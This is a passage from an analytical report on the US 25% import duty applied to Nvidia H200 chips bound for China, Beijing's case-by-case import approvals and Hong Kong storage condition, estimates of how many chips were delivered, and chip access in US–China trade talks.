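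The Export Control Reform Act poses a separate problem because it bans any fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence. BIS did not mention the 25% duty in the January rule, so the government can say that the licence is free and the tariff is separate. Dong calls this separation "formal, not functional". No court appears to have interpreted the ban, so the argument that the duty violates it is hard to assess, but a judge could rule on it without deciding where importing ends and exporting begins.

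### Who could challenge the duty

Nvidia has the most obvious standing to sue because it would pay the duty, but it has little reason to, since the government could stop granting licences if Nvidia won.

Dong proposes many other plaintiffs, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, and American buyers whose orders might arrive late. A plaintiff must show that a ruling would remedy its injury. These companies are harmed by the exports rather than the duty, and a court could strike down the duty but leave the January rule in place, in which case Nvidia would sell the same chips more cheaply. Dong answers that Trump's own statements show he would not have allowed the sales without the payment, but a judge would have to predict that he would stop them once the duty was gone.

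The one lawsuit that the Congressional Research Service identified in March 2026 did not ask the court to block the duty. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware on the day Trump signed the proclamation, according to *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China* (Montgomery, 2026). They alleged unlawful agreements with the government but asked only for company records.

### Possible changes to the proclamation

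Trump told the commerce secretary to update him by 1 July 2026 on the market for data-centre chips, so that he could decide whether to modify the tariff. The Commerce Department had not published a report by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). The proclamation requires only an update to the president, so he may have received one privately.

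Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, found that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the United States almost free of the duty in the first half of 2026, and attributed this to the data-centre exemption. The performance bands probably explain much of it too, because Blackwell chips fall outside them. If Trump ended the exemption without widening the bands, the duty would still apply to few of the newest servers.

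Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* reported that officials were considering a wider tariff. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* attributes similar plans to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, with exemptions for companies that commit to American manufacturing. Neither report describes a change to the duty on H200s bound for China. A wider tariff could help the government in court, since a duty that Americans also paid would look less like a tax on exports.

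### The duty on one chip

The duty is 25% of the value declared at customs, which can differ from the price the Chinese customer pays. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* instructs importers to report this "entered value". Under general customs law, it is usually the price the buyer pays for goods sold for export to the United States. For an H200, that could be the price Nvidia pays a manufacturer in Asia, which would be well below what Nvidia charges its customers. Nvidia's customs declarations, which would show the declared value, are confidential.

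Suppose Nvidia sells an H200 to a Chinese company for $25,000, a round figure chosen for illustration. If it declares the full selling price, the calculation is:

$25,000 × 0.25 = $6,250

If it instead declares a manufacturer's price of, say, $10,000, the duty is $2,500, or only 10% of the selling price. Trump had promised the United States 25% of the chips' dollar value, which it would receive only if the declared price were the full selling price.

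### Who bears the cost

The importer pays the duty to the customs service but may recover some or all of it by charging the Chinese buyer more. To keep $25,000 after duty in the first case, Nvidia would have to charge about $33,300, because the declared value would rise with the price. In the second case, it would have to charge $27,500.

There is little evidence on how Nvidia and its Chinese buyers would split the cost of the duty. Dong expects Chinese companies to accept an extra 15% or 25% in return for such powerful chips. But Dong also cites Nvidia's warning that it might not be able to pass on "all or any" of the 15% charge on the H20, and argues that states could sue over the corporate tax they would lose as a result. The two sides could share the duty, but each dollar of it would come out of either Nvidia's profit or the buyer's budget. The federal government would also lose some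 corporate income tax on whatever part Nvidia absorbed.

### Comparison with the H20 arrangement

Under the 15% arrangement for the H20, the US government would earn money only if Nvidia made a sale. The 25% duty on the H200 is due when the chip enters the United States. If Beijing then blocks the delivery, Nvidia has already incurred the duty and cannot reclaim it by exporting the chip elsewhere.

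The higher rate does not necessarily bring in more money per chip. A 15% share of revenue on a $25,000 sale would be $3,750, more than the $2,500 duty in the second case. The duty raises more only if the declared value is above 60% of the selling price.

The H20 arrangement was also more exposed to the ban on licence fees, because Trump openly described the payment as the price of permission. The Cato Institute considered the arrangement probably unconstitutional as well. But Clark Packard, a Cato researcher, wrote in Reason (2025) that it was likely legal under *Peck & Co. v. Lowe*, the 1918 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a general income tax on an exporter. That precedent fits poorly, since the 15% applied only to particular chips sold to one country.

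The government does not appear to have published how much it has collected under either arrangement. Nvidia reported about $60 million in H20 revenue under the August 2025 licences, and a 15% share of that would be about $9 million. If ByteDance and Tencent each received 10,000 H200s, as BGR reported, the 25% duty would come to $125 million at a declared value of $25,000 per chip, or $50 million at $10,000.

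## China's import approvals and the Hong Kong condition

Even when the US government has licensed a sale, a Chinese company needs its own government's permission to bring H200s into mainland China. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, judges each purchase separately, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Purchases through distributors also need permission. In August 2026, Lenovo and other Nvidia partners told Chinese customers that they could order H200 products again, but those orders would still need NDRC approval, as Goel notes in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* (2026).

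At least three other agencies take part. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology joined the NDRC in asking Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many chips they expected to need, according to Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions, H200 cleared for China under tight controls*. The Ministry of Commerce also approves purchases, and the customs administration can stop a shipment at the border regardless of what the ministries have told the buyer.

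The Chinese government has not published an application form, a list of criteria or a deadline for decisions. A company mainly has to show why a Chinese chip would not meet its needs, according to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), citing The Information. Officials asked H20 buyers similar questions in 2025, when they summoned Tencent and ByteDance to explain their purchases (The Express Tribune, 2025). Officials also considered making companies buy a certain number of Chinese chips for each H200, but nobody has reported that they adopted this rule.

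Almost everything known about the procedure comes from anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters, the Financial Times, Bloomberg or The Information. Their accounts agree on the general direction of policy but conflict on when Beijing granted any approvals.

### The block and the conditional approval of January 2026

Soon after President Trump's announcement of 8 December 2025, Chinese officials called Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to emergency meetings and asked them to assess their demand for Nvidia's chips, according to Liu's *China Weighs Nvidia Chip Purchase in Emergency Meetings With Tech Companies*. In early January, officials told companies to suspend their purchase plans while the government settled the terms.

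Chinese officials then took a harder line on 13 January, the day BIS released its new rule, when they summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the H200 unless necessary. That week the customs authorities also told customs agents, who clear goods for importers, that the chip could not enter the country. The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*, a reprint of a Reuters report, quotes one person who called the instructions "basically a ban for now". Officials gave no reasons and did not say how long the measures would last. They left room for special cases, and The Information gave university research laboratories as an example.

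Two weeks later, Reuters reported that China had approved its first H200 imports. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could buy a combined total of more than 400,000 chips, and other companies were queuing for later batches, according to TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026). Officials approved the imports while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was visiting China.

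A second Reuters report, reprinted in The Standard as *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips*, added DeepSeek to the list of approved buyers. It said the industry and commerce ministries had agreed to the purchases, but the NDRC was still deciding what conditions to attach. Huang told reporters on 29 January that Nvidia had not heard of any approval and that he believed China was still finalising the licence.

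The January figure of 400,000 is therefore best read as the number of chips two ministries were willing to consider, subject to terms nobody had yet written. The approved buyers did not place purchase orders, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory.

### The months without deliveries

At first, the United States was also holding up sales. In early February the State Department was pressing for tighter terms and a national security review before any customer received a licence. BIS had approved the larger purchases by 11 May, which left China's permission as the main obstacle.

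In March, Reuters reported that Nvidia had won Beijing's approval to sell the H200, and Huang told CNBC that the company had clearance. But in May the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the Chinese government had not let companies buy the chips. Chinese officials were still withholding approval in July, according to The Standard's *China plans to let top AI firms buy limited Nvidia H200 chips*.

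Huang and Lutnick could both have been right. Beijing may have told Nvidia in March that the H200 was acceptable in principle without approving any particular order, and under a case-by-case system a company cannot import chips with only a general clearance. Huang also had a commercial reason to sound optimistic, and Lutnick a political reason to blame Beijing. Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that Kessler, the head of BIS, was still calling the shipments "trivial" in July, which supports Lutnick's account.

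### The July limits

On 8 July The Information reported that China planned to let some of its biggest AI companies buy a small number of H200s to relieve a shortage of computing power. Officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek to expect permission soon. The South China Morning Post also reported the plan, citing its own source.

The details of the limits do come from The Information alone. Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026), a note from a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, lists three:

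- The total could be fewer than 200,000 chips, less than half of what companies had requested early in the year.
- Companies could use the chips only for training and would have to use Chinese processors for inference.
- The chips could process only public data, which ruled out sensitive material such as information about Chinese customers.

A total of 200,000 chips is small even compared with the US licences, since three buyers licensed for 75,000 each could together buy more. It is also half of the 400,000 reported in January, which suggests that the earlier figure was close to what the companies had requested.

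The limit reserves the H200 for training models, where it most outperforms the alternatives. It also leaves Chinese chipmakers to supply the chips that run finished models, a market that grows with the number of users.

The limit would be difficult to enforce because the same chip can handle both training and inference, and a company can switch between them by loading different software. The line between the two is also unclear. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, a model writes many answers and a program scores them, so much of the computing is technically inference. An inspector could fairly easily spot H200s used to answer questions from the public, but would have more trouble classifying a company's internal experiments.

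The restriction to public data may hinder the companies in the later stages of training. Developers can train the basic version of a language model largely on public text, but they often improve it with records of how customers use their products. ByteDance and Tencent have an enormous supply of these records. A strict reading of the restriction would keep the records off the H200s, and the companies would have to do this part of the training on other chips.

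Trivium expected the plan to let Trump claim a success while Beijing conceded little. It also warned against treating the plan as settled until money and chips had changed hands.

### The August easing

The 10,000-chip deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed that summer, and the Financial Times reported in August that a few other Chinese companies might soon get similar shipments. But in early November Beijing had still not approved large-volume imports into the mainland, and chips were stockpiled in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report.

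Under a new condition described in the August report, Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland. Regulators told them they could ship the chips to Hong Kong and use them there, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*. If a company had American permission for 75,000 chips and brought 10,000 into the mainland, it would have to find room in Hong Kong for the other 65,000 or not buy them.

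Hong Kong is part of China but remains a separate customs territory with its own border controls, so a chip that lands there has not yet entered the mainland for customs purposes. The city already handles more than half of China's chip imports, worth about $124 billion between January and May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*.

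Engineers in Beijing or Shenzhen can use a data centre in Hong Kong over a network link. This arrangement suits training because nobody is waiting for an instant reply. A company sends the training data once, runs the chips for weeks and retrieves the finished weights. But sending personal data from the mainland to Hong Kong counts as a cross-border transfer under Chinese law, which gives companies another reason to use only public data there. None of the reports connects the Hong Kong condition with the training limit, so it is unclear whether a company could use its Hong Kong chips for inference.

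### Data centres and electricity in Hong Kong

Goel reports that Hong Kong's limited data centre capacity and power constraints could make it hard for companies to install large numbers of the chips there. An industry source quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *China Allows Import of Nvidia H200 Chips to Mainland* called the situation a dilemma because everyone needed the chips but "it is difficult to find ways to use them in Hong Kong".

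Engadget's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* goes further and says the companies have no data centres in the city. This is probably too strong, because Tencent already sells cloud services from Hong Kong. But a building for ordinary cloud servers may not have enough power or cooling for racks of AI chips.

The reports give no figures for spare capacity, but the demand is easy to estimate. An H200 uses up to 700 watts. The 65,000 chips in the example above would therefore need:

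65,000 × 700 W = 45.5 megawatts

If Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent each installed that many, the total would be about 137 megawatts. The stockpile of roughly 600,000 chips would need 420 megawatts. The rest of each server, the network equipment and the cooling would add a good deal more. For comparison, the American duty exemption for very large data centres starts at 100 megawatts.

A company could build a new data centre in Hong Kong, but construction would take time, and the H200 was already two years old when Trump approved its sale. If Beijing later admitted more chips to the mainland, the company would be left with an expensive building in a city where land is scarce. If Beijing tightened its policy instead, the company might not be able to fill the building.

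The stockpile suggests that most buyers did not try and used Hong Kong mainly for storage. The people who described it to Reuters said the chips were in storage, awaiting shipment to the mainland.

### Hong Kong under US export law

US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped recognising the city as a separate destination in December 2020, after Trump declared it no longer autonomous enough to be treated differently from the mainland. Exporting an H200 to Hong Kong therefore requires the same licence as exporting one to Beijing. The case-by-case review that BIS introduced for China and Macau in January 2026 should also cover Hong Kong, although the rule's summary does not name the city.

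The other requirements also apply to Hong Kong, so a chip flown there directly from Taiwan would face a presumption of denial, just like one flown to Shanghai.

The Next Web describes Hong Kong data centres as a loophole that BIS tried to close on 31 May 2026, when it clarified that companies headquartered in China need a licence wherever they operate. The clarification made little difference in Hong Kong, where the licence requirement already applied.

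When ByteDance moves a server from Hong Kong to Guangdong, Chinese customs treats it as an import, and ByteDance needs the NDRC's approval. US law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the server has not left the country. The January rule keeps a presumption of denial for transfers within China, as Covington notes, but BIS defines such a transfer as a change in who uses an item or what they use it for. A company that moved its own chips between its own sites and kept using them for the same work might not be making a transfer.

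Moving the chips from Hong Kong to Guangdong could breach the US export licence. A licence authorises only the transaction described in the application, and an H200 exporter has to describe the physical security at the site that receives the chips. If the application named a data centre in Hong Kong, BIS could object when the chips were moved to Guangdong. If it named the Guangdong site from the start, with Hong Kong as a stop, the move would complete the licensed delivery. The licences are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which description Nvidia used.

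Selling the chips to another mainland company would clearly count as a transfer and face the presumption of denial. A buyer that cannot find room for its chips in Hong Kong can therefore do little with them legally except wait.

### What Chinese officials have said publicly

Chinese officials have said very little on the record about these events. The NDRC and the industry ministry did not answer Reuters' questions about the customs block in January, the conditional approvals later that month or the Hong Kong stockpile in November. The Hong Kong government did not comment on the stockpile either.

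The foreign ministry has talked mainly about American policy. Asked on 12 November 2026 about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University had obtained several H200s despite US controls, spokesperson Mao Ning said she was "not aware of the specific situation" and objected to the United States "overstretching" national security, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). On 18 November, the day after Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips, another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied only that China had already explained its position on American chip exports many times, according to Wen Wei Po's *英偉達將不再向中國提供H200芯片？* (2026).

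The commerce ministry was more forceful about the new US rules on remote access to chips. It expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and accused Washington of departing from an agreement between the two countries' leaders, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026). Protesting against American limits on chips while imposing its own is somewhat awkward for Beijing, which may be one reason it has never publicly confirmed the import restrictions.

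### Beijing's reported motives

According to most accounts, the restrictions are mainly meant to protect Chinese chipmakers. Lutnick said in May that the Chinese government was "trying to keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry". The Information and the Financial Times reported similar explanations from people in the industry. A new chipmaker needs large orders to pay for its next design and customers who will find the faults in its current one. If Alibaba and Tencent could buy as many H200s as they liked, Chinese suppliers would lose some of those orders and customers.

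The training limit fits this motive well. The Hong Kong condition fits it less well, because an H200 in Hong Kong can replace a Chinese training chip as effectively as one in Shanghai if the same engineers use it over a network. The condition protects Chinese chipmakers mainly because companies have trouble installing the chips in Hong Kong.

Washington's reversals over the H20 had strengthened a related but separate concern, the fear of dependence. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, argued in December 2025 that a temporary loosening could not repair the trust that erratic American policy had damaged.

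Software makes Chinese companies more dependent on Nvidia. Programmers write code for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, the company's own programming tools, and much of that code needs rewriting before it will run well on a Chinese chip. In July 2025 *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an interview warning that Nvidia used CUDA to lock in customers. Each year of work on H200s would add to the code a company had to convert later. A small, capped supply reduces this risk, because a company that also has to run its models on Chinese chips must keep its software working on both.

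The third motive is suspicion of the chips themselves, and here the Chinese government has acted openly. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. State media warned that foreign chips might let someone spy on users, track the hardware or shut it down. Nvidia denied wrongdoing, and the Emerging Technology Observatory cites no technical evidence for the allegation.

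That summons concerned the H20, but some of the conditions reported for the H200 address the same security concerns. In January, Bloomberg reported that Beijing would bar the military, government agencies, state-owned companies and operators of critical infrastructure from using the chip, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). The public-data limit would also reduce the harm if a chip did leak information. The laboratory stop in the United States probably does not ease those concerns, since a Chinese security official could easily see it as an opportunity for tampering.

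Security concerns alone do not explain the policy, because regulators who really believed the H200 had a backdoor would have little reason to let China's most important AI companies train models on it. The limits on the number of chips and on their use for inference make more sense as industrial policy. In January, Reuters also raised the possibility that Beijing was using the restrictions to bargain with Washington, but its sources could not say which motive mattered most.

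### The companies' case for more chips

Chinese technology companies made their case in private. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent declined to answer Reuters' questions in November, so evidence of their position comes from anonymous employees, outside analysts and the size of their orders.

In 2025, people in the industry said that companies still wanted Nvidia chips because the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon could not supply enough. Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer in Shanghai, gave a similar explanation for the change of policy in July 2026, telling the South China Morning Post that domestic chips were unlikely to meet demand in the near term.

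Engineers at Chinese companies also said Nvidia's chips performed better. The difference matters most in training, for which most Chinese AI companies still relied on Nvidia in August 2026, according to the Financial Times. With slower chips, a company waits longer for each experiment's result and can try fewer ideas before a competitor releases its next model.

By December 2025 Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, nearly three times the 700,000 that Nvidia had in stock. The 400,000 chips in the January approvals would have met about a fifth of that demand, and the July limit less than a tenth. The companies probably ordered more than they needed, since buyers who expect rationing have an incentive to do so. Still, two million chips at around $27,000 each would have cost about $54 billion, and few companies would risk ordering on that scale without a serious need.

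Officials could answer that Chinese developers were doing well without the chips. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released K3, a model that nearly matched the best American ones, when at most a handful of licensed H200s had arrived. The companies could reply that they had trained their models partly on Nvidia chips bought earlier or rented abroad, and would need more to keep up. Analysts told the South China Morning Post that the July plan was a "middle-ground solution" that would ease the shortage of chips for training while Chinese chipmakers improved their products. The plan gave the companies enough H200s for some of their most important projects but left them dependent on the NDRC for every further order.

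## How many chips were delivered, and where they went

At least 20,000 licensed H200s had probably reached Chinese companies by mid-August 2026. Nvidia's revenue suggests that it had sold about 67,000 to 89,000 by late October, while Reuters' sources said that about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong. These numbers are hard to fit together. Neither government has published a count of deliveries, so the estimates come from one official's testimony, a few anonymous people and a revenue figure that Nvidia gave investors. Each measures something different:

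| Source | What it measures | Quantity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, 14 July | Licensed shipments to the mainland and Hong Kong | "Very few" | Testimony to Congress |
| Financial Times, 18 August | H200s received by ByteDance and Tencent | About 10,000 each | Two anonymous people |
| Reuters, early November | H200s obtained by several large internet companies | About 10,000 each | One anonymous person |
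| Reuters, early November | H200s stored in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Two anonymous people |
| Nvidia, 17 November | Licensed Hopper products sold to China, 27 July to 25 October | $2.4 billion | Statement to investors |

### Kessler's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the only official account. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that "very few shipments against licenses for H200s and equivalents have taken place," according to Quaggin. "Equivalents" presumably refers to AMD's MI325X, which BIS licenses under the same rule.

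Kessler was counting licensed shipments to the mainland and Hong Kong, which excludes smuggled chips. If he was right, nobody could have had a large licensed stockpile in Hong Kong in mid-July.

He gave no number, and he had a motive to stress how small the shipments were, since committee members were attacking him for approving the licences. But his department had also given Congress a confidential list of the applications and their status, as AsiaOne notes, so a misleading answer would have been risky.

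### The deliveries reported in August and November

On 18 August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s "in recent weeks". Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report (The Standard, 2026). Kessler is unlikely to have called 20,000 chips trivial, so if both accounts are right, most of them arrived in the five weeks after the testimony.

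In early November a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that several major Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each. A later Reuters story, reprinted by AsiaOne, credits the figure to "people", but the original report credits only one person. If "several" means four or five companies, the total is about 40,000 to 50,000 chips. That total probably already includes ByteDance and Tencent's 20,000 chips, so they should not be added again.

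### When deliveries resumed

Nvidia had not delivered any licensed H200s to China when Reuters reported the US approvals in May 2026, but Kessler had confirmed by 14 July that shipments had begun. The first large deliveries followed in the weeks before 18 August.

The shipments became associated with September because some outlets covered them late. BGR announced Nvidia's return to China on 7 September, but its article dates the ByteDance and Tencent shipments to August and reports no new ones.

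Nvidia probably shipped chips to China in September, though no source describes a particular shipment and the company has not published monthly figures. In mid-August the Financial Times named only two companies that had received chips and expected others to follow soon. If those two had received about 20,000 chips between them, Nvidia must have made most of its $2.4 billion of sales in the roughly ten weeks from then to 25 October.

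Nvidia's own forecast does not rule out the August deliveries. On 26 August, eight days after the Financial Times report, Nvidia told investors that it was "not assuming any Data Center compute revenue from China" for the current quarter, which had begun on 27 July (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia could have left China out of the forecast without predicting zero sales, because Beijing could have stopped the imports at any time and 20,000 chips would have been worth about half a percent of the $108 billion that Nvidia expected to earn.

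### Whether the August chips entered the mainland

News outlets disagree about where the 20,000 chips went. Tom's Hardware reported that they had entered mainland China, and Engadget wrote that Beijing was allowing the two companies to import them. The Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞 also called them approved imports in *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*. But The Next Web wrote that they might have stopped in Hong Kong, and BGR wrote that they could go no further than the city and that companies could use them only there.

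These outlets were all interpreting the same Financial Times report, so how many of them favor a reading doesn't show whether it is right. The report said that Beijing had let small batches into the mainland and that it wanted companies to keep their hardware outside the mainland. BGR seems to have applied the Hong Kong condition to every chip. The two claims are consistent if the condition applied only to the rest of each company's American allowance.

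Three people told Reuters that China had allowed some of the chips in over the previous few months, according to AsiaOne. The August chips therefore probably entered the mainland.

Some doubt remains about whether the chips reached mainland China, because nobody has identified a data centre there that houses them. Reuters' source for the figure of 10,000 chips per company said only that the companies had "obtained" them, which they could have done in Hong Kong. If so, the same chips might be counted in both the delivery figures and the stockpile.

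EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a university procurement result from 21 October that lists two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. This is evidence of a few H200s in China, but weak evidence of official deliveries, because the university could have bought them from an unofficial dealer.

### How many chips $2.4 billion would buy

Nvidia has not published the price it charges Chinese customers. Reports of the orders that Chinese companies had placed by December 2025 put it at around $27,000 per chip, which gives:

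$2,400,000,000 ÷ $27,000 ≈ 88,900 chips

The estimate is lower if Nvidia raised its price to cover the 25% duty. It would have to charge $36,000 to keep $27,000 after paying duty on the full selling price, and $2.4 billion would then represent about 66,700 chips. The count would also be lower if the revenue included circuit boards or other equipment sold with the chips, which is possible because Nvidia's figure covers "licensed Hopper data centre products" in general.

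Prices inside China are much higher. Someone was offering an eight-chip H200 server for more than 6 million yuan at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. EconoTimes points out that this was a quote and that nobody has confirmed a sale. At roughly 6.6 yuan to the dollar, the possible prices and the number of chips they imply are:

| Price per chip | Basis | Chips for $2.4 billion |
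|---|---|---|
| $27,000 | Reported price for the December 2025 orders | 88,900 |
| $36,000 | The same price with the full duty added | 66,700 |
| $38,000 | Server price in late 2025, divided by eight | 63,000 |
| $66,000 | University purchase, October 2026 | 36,000 |
| $114,000 | Server quote, October 2026, divided by eight | 21,000 |

The last row is close to the 20,000 chips reported in August, almost certainly by coincidence. Dealers' prices include their own profit and a scarcity premium, neither of which goes to Nvidia, and a server also contains processors, memory and cooling equipment. The most reasonable estimate is 67,000 to 89,000 chips.

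Nvidia therefore seems to have sold more chips than the press has reported as delivered. At $27,000 each, the 20,000 chips for ByteDance and Tencent would have cost about $540 million, less than a quarter of the total. Even five companies with 10,000 chips each would account for only $1.35 billion.

By contrast, the stockpile of 600,000 chips would be worth $16.2 billion at $27,000 each, nearly seven times the revenue Nvidia reported.

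### Why sales exceed the reported deliveries

Timing may explain part of the difference. Under American accounting rules, a company records a sale when the buyer gains control of the goods. Nvidia often sells to distributors and server makers, which then supply the companies that use the chips. If Nvidia sold 10,000 H200s to a server maker in September, it could record the revenue that month, even if the servers were still in a warehouse in November and ByteDance, the final customer, had received none of them.

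Chinese companies may also have received unreported chips. If each company received one batch of 10,000, it would take about nine companies to account for 89,000 chips. "Several" usually suggests fewer than that, and nine would be nearly all of the ten or so companies that the United States had approved by May. At the higher price of $36,000 per chip, it would take about seven companies. ByteDance and Tencent could also have received a second batch after August.

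Three people told Reuters that small quantities of chips had also gone through intermediaries and indirect routes, but they did not say how many. If the intermediaries were authorised distributors, Nvidia's revenue would include sales of those chips. Smuggled chips would not appear as licensed sales to China, so they cannot explain why that revenue is so high.

The simplest explanation is that Nvidia sold chips to server makers and distributors, because then the reported deliveries and Nvidia's revenue could both be correct. In that case, some of the chips in Hong Kong would already have been paid for.

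### Who owns the chips in Hong Kong

Nvidia probably still owned most of the stockpile. According to 信報財經新聞, the Financial Times' sources said in August that the company had about 500,000 H200s in stock, mainly reserved for Chinese customers but held back by Beijing's restrictions. Nvidia would not record revenue from chips it still owned, wherever it stored them.

The revenue figures support the same conclusion. If Nvidia sold 89,000 chips in the quarter and all of them were still in Hong Kong, that quarter's sales would not account for the other 511,000. Nvidia is unlikely to have sold many of those earlier, since Kessler had seen so few shipments by mid-July. It could have sold some to a manufacturer and recorded the revenue under another country, but such sales would have to account for hundreds of thousands of chips.

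Nvidia's ownership does not explain how the chips got to Hong Kong. The Financial Times' sources do not appear to have said where the 500,000 chips were in August. The chips could have been in Taiwan or the United States. Even if all of them later went to Hong Kong, another 100,000 must have come from elsewhere, such as new production or chips already sold to distributors.

### Whether the figure of 600,000 is right

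The export licences are one of several reasons to doubt the size of the stockpile. BIS had approved 879,868 chips by 11 May, including at least 300,000 from AMD, so it could have approved no more than 579,868 from Nvidia. A stockpile of 600,000 would have required all of those approvals and some later ones, not counting the chips that had already reached the mainland.

If almost no chips had reached Hong Kong by 14 July, exporters would have had to send about 37,000 a week to build a stockpile of 600,000 by early November. An American laboratory would also have had to test samples from every shipment.

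If the chips had passed through the United States, the importer would also have owed a duty of about $4 billion at a declared value of $27,000 each, or $1.5 billion at $10,000 each, with no refund on re-export. Paying that duty on chips that Beijing had not agreed to admit would have been a large risk for Nvidia. BIS could have let Nvidia avoid the duty by shipping directly from Taiwan, but it would have had to set aside its own presumption of denial on a huge scale.

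The figure could still be right. "About 600,000" could mean 550,000, and BIS approved more buyers after May. Nvidia might also have accepted the risk if it expected Beijing to relent. But Reuters' two sources may have been describing all the H200s that Nvidia had set aside for China, only some of which were in Hong Kong. They could also have confused the number in storage with the number licensed, since the two are so close. The size of the stockpile is much less certain than Nvidia's revenue, and a smaller stockpile would fit the other evidence better.

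### Records that would settle the count

BIS could answer most of these questions from documents that the US government already has. Exporters file a record of each licensed shipment, with the quantity, value, licence number and recipient. The H200 records would show how many chips had left the United States and when. The House committee's licensing records stop before the first deliveries, so a later release would need to include shipments as well as approvals.

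Customs receipts would be a good check on the stockpile. The duty on 89,000 chips would be about $220 million at a declared value of $10,000 each, or $600 million at $27,000. On 600,000 chips, it would be $1.5 billion even at the lower value. If U.S. Customs and Border Protection collected less than $1 billion from the duty, the whole stockpile is very unlikely to have come through the United States.

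Export records do not necessarily show who owned the chips once they arrived. To establish ownership, an investigator would need Nvidia's inventory records, its sales contracts and the receipts from the Hong Kong warehouses. The contracts would also show when each buyer gained control of its chips and the price it paid, which would replace the $27,000 estimate.

Only Chinese records could show how many chips entered the mainland. The customs administration would have a declaration for each official import, and the NDRC should know which purchases it approved. Comparing the two would show whether ByteDance and Tencent each brought in their 10,000 chips and which other companies did the same. The comparison would still leave out chips that crossed the border without a declaration.

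## Chip access in the US–China negotiations

The United States and China have no known agreement to exchange H200s for anything. President Trump and Xi Jinping met four times between October 2025 and November 2026, and their governments announced deals on soybeans, aircraft, tariffs, rare earths and giant pandas, but none on AI chips.

But governments can leave the most sensitive part of a bargain out of their public statements, and Reuters has referred to a licensing agreement that the two governments negotiated for the chips. It therefore helps to compare officials' statements about chips at each meeting with their actions on chips in the weeks before and after.

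### Rare earths and the H20

The best-documented trade of chip access involved the weaker H20 and came a few months before the first of these meetings. In April 2025 the United States blocked the H20, and China began requiring export licences for several of the rare earths, a group of 17 metals whose uses include the powerful magnets in car motors and missiles. China refines most of the world's supply, and American carmakers soon ran short of magnets.

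When the administration allowed H20 sales to China again in July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told reporters that the administration had included the chip in a deal with China over magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the controls a "negotiating chip" that American officials had used at talks in Geneva and London.

In hindsight, the United States gained more from the deal, because American companies could buy magnets again while Chinese regulators told Chinese companies not to buy the H20.

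### The truce of October 2025

Trump and Xi agreed the trade truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Three weeks earlier, China had announced much broader rare-earth controls that would have covered even foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese material. Chinese officials would have judged sales for making advanced chips case by case, as BIS now does with H200 licences.

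The two governments described the rare-earth terms differently. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China had agreed to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* describes a suspension, alongside a tariff truce that would last until November 2026. Later events support the second description. In November 2026 China renewed its waivers for certain critical minerals for just two months, so the controls still exist and Beijing can bring them back by letting the waivers expire.

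China also promised to end its retaliation against American chipmakers. This did not oblige anyone in China to buy their products.

The United States lowered a tariff on Chinese goods and suspended a new export control for a year. The control would have extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by those already on it. American officials usually say that export controls are a matter of national security and not open to negotiation. In Busan they did negotiate over one, so it is plausible that they also traded chip access.

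But the truce does not seem to have covered AI chips. Trump told reporters after the meeting that he and Xi had discussed chips, though not Blackwell, and that China would talk to Nvidia about purchases. Soon afterwards he rejected the sale of the B30A, the cut-down Blackwell chip.

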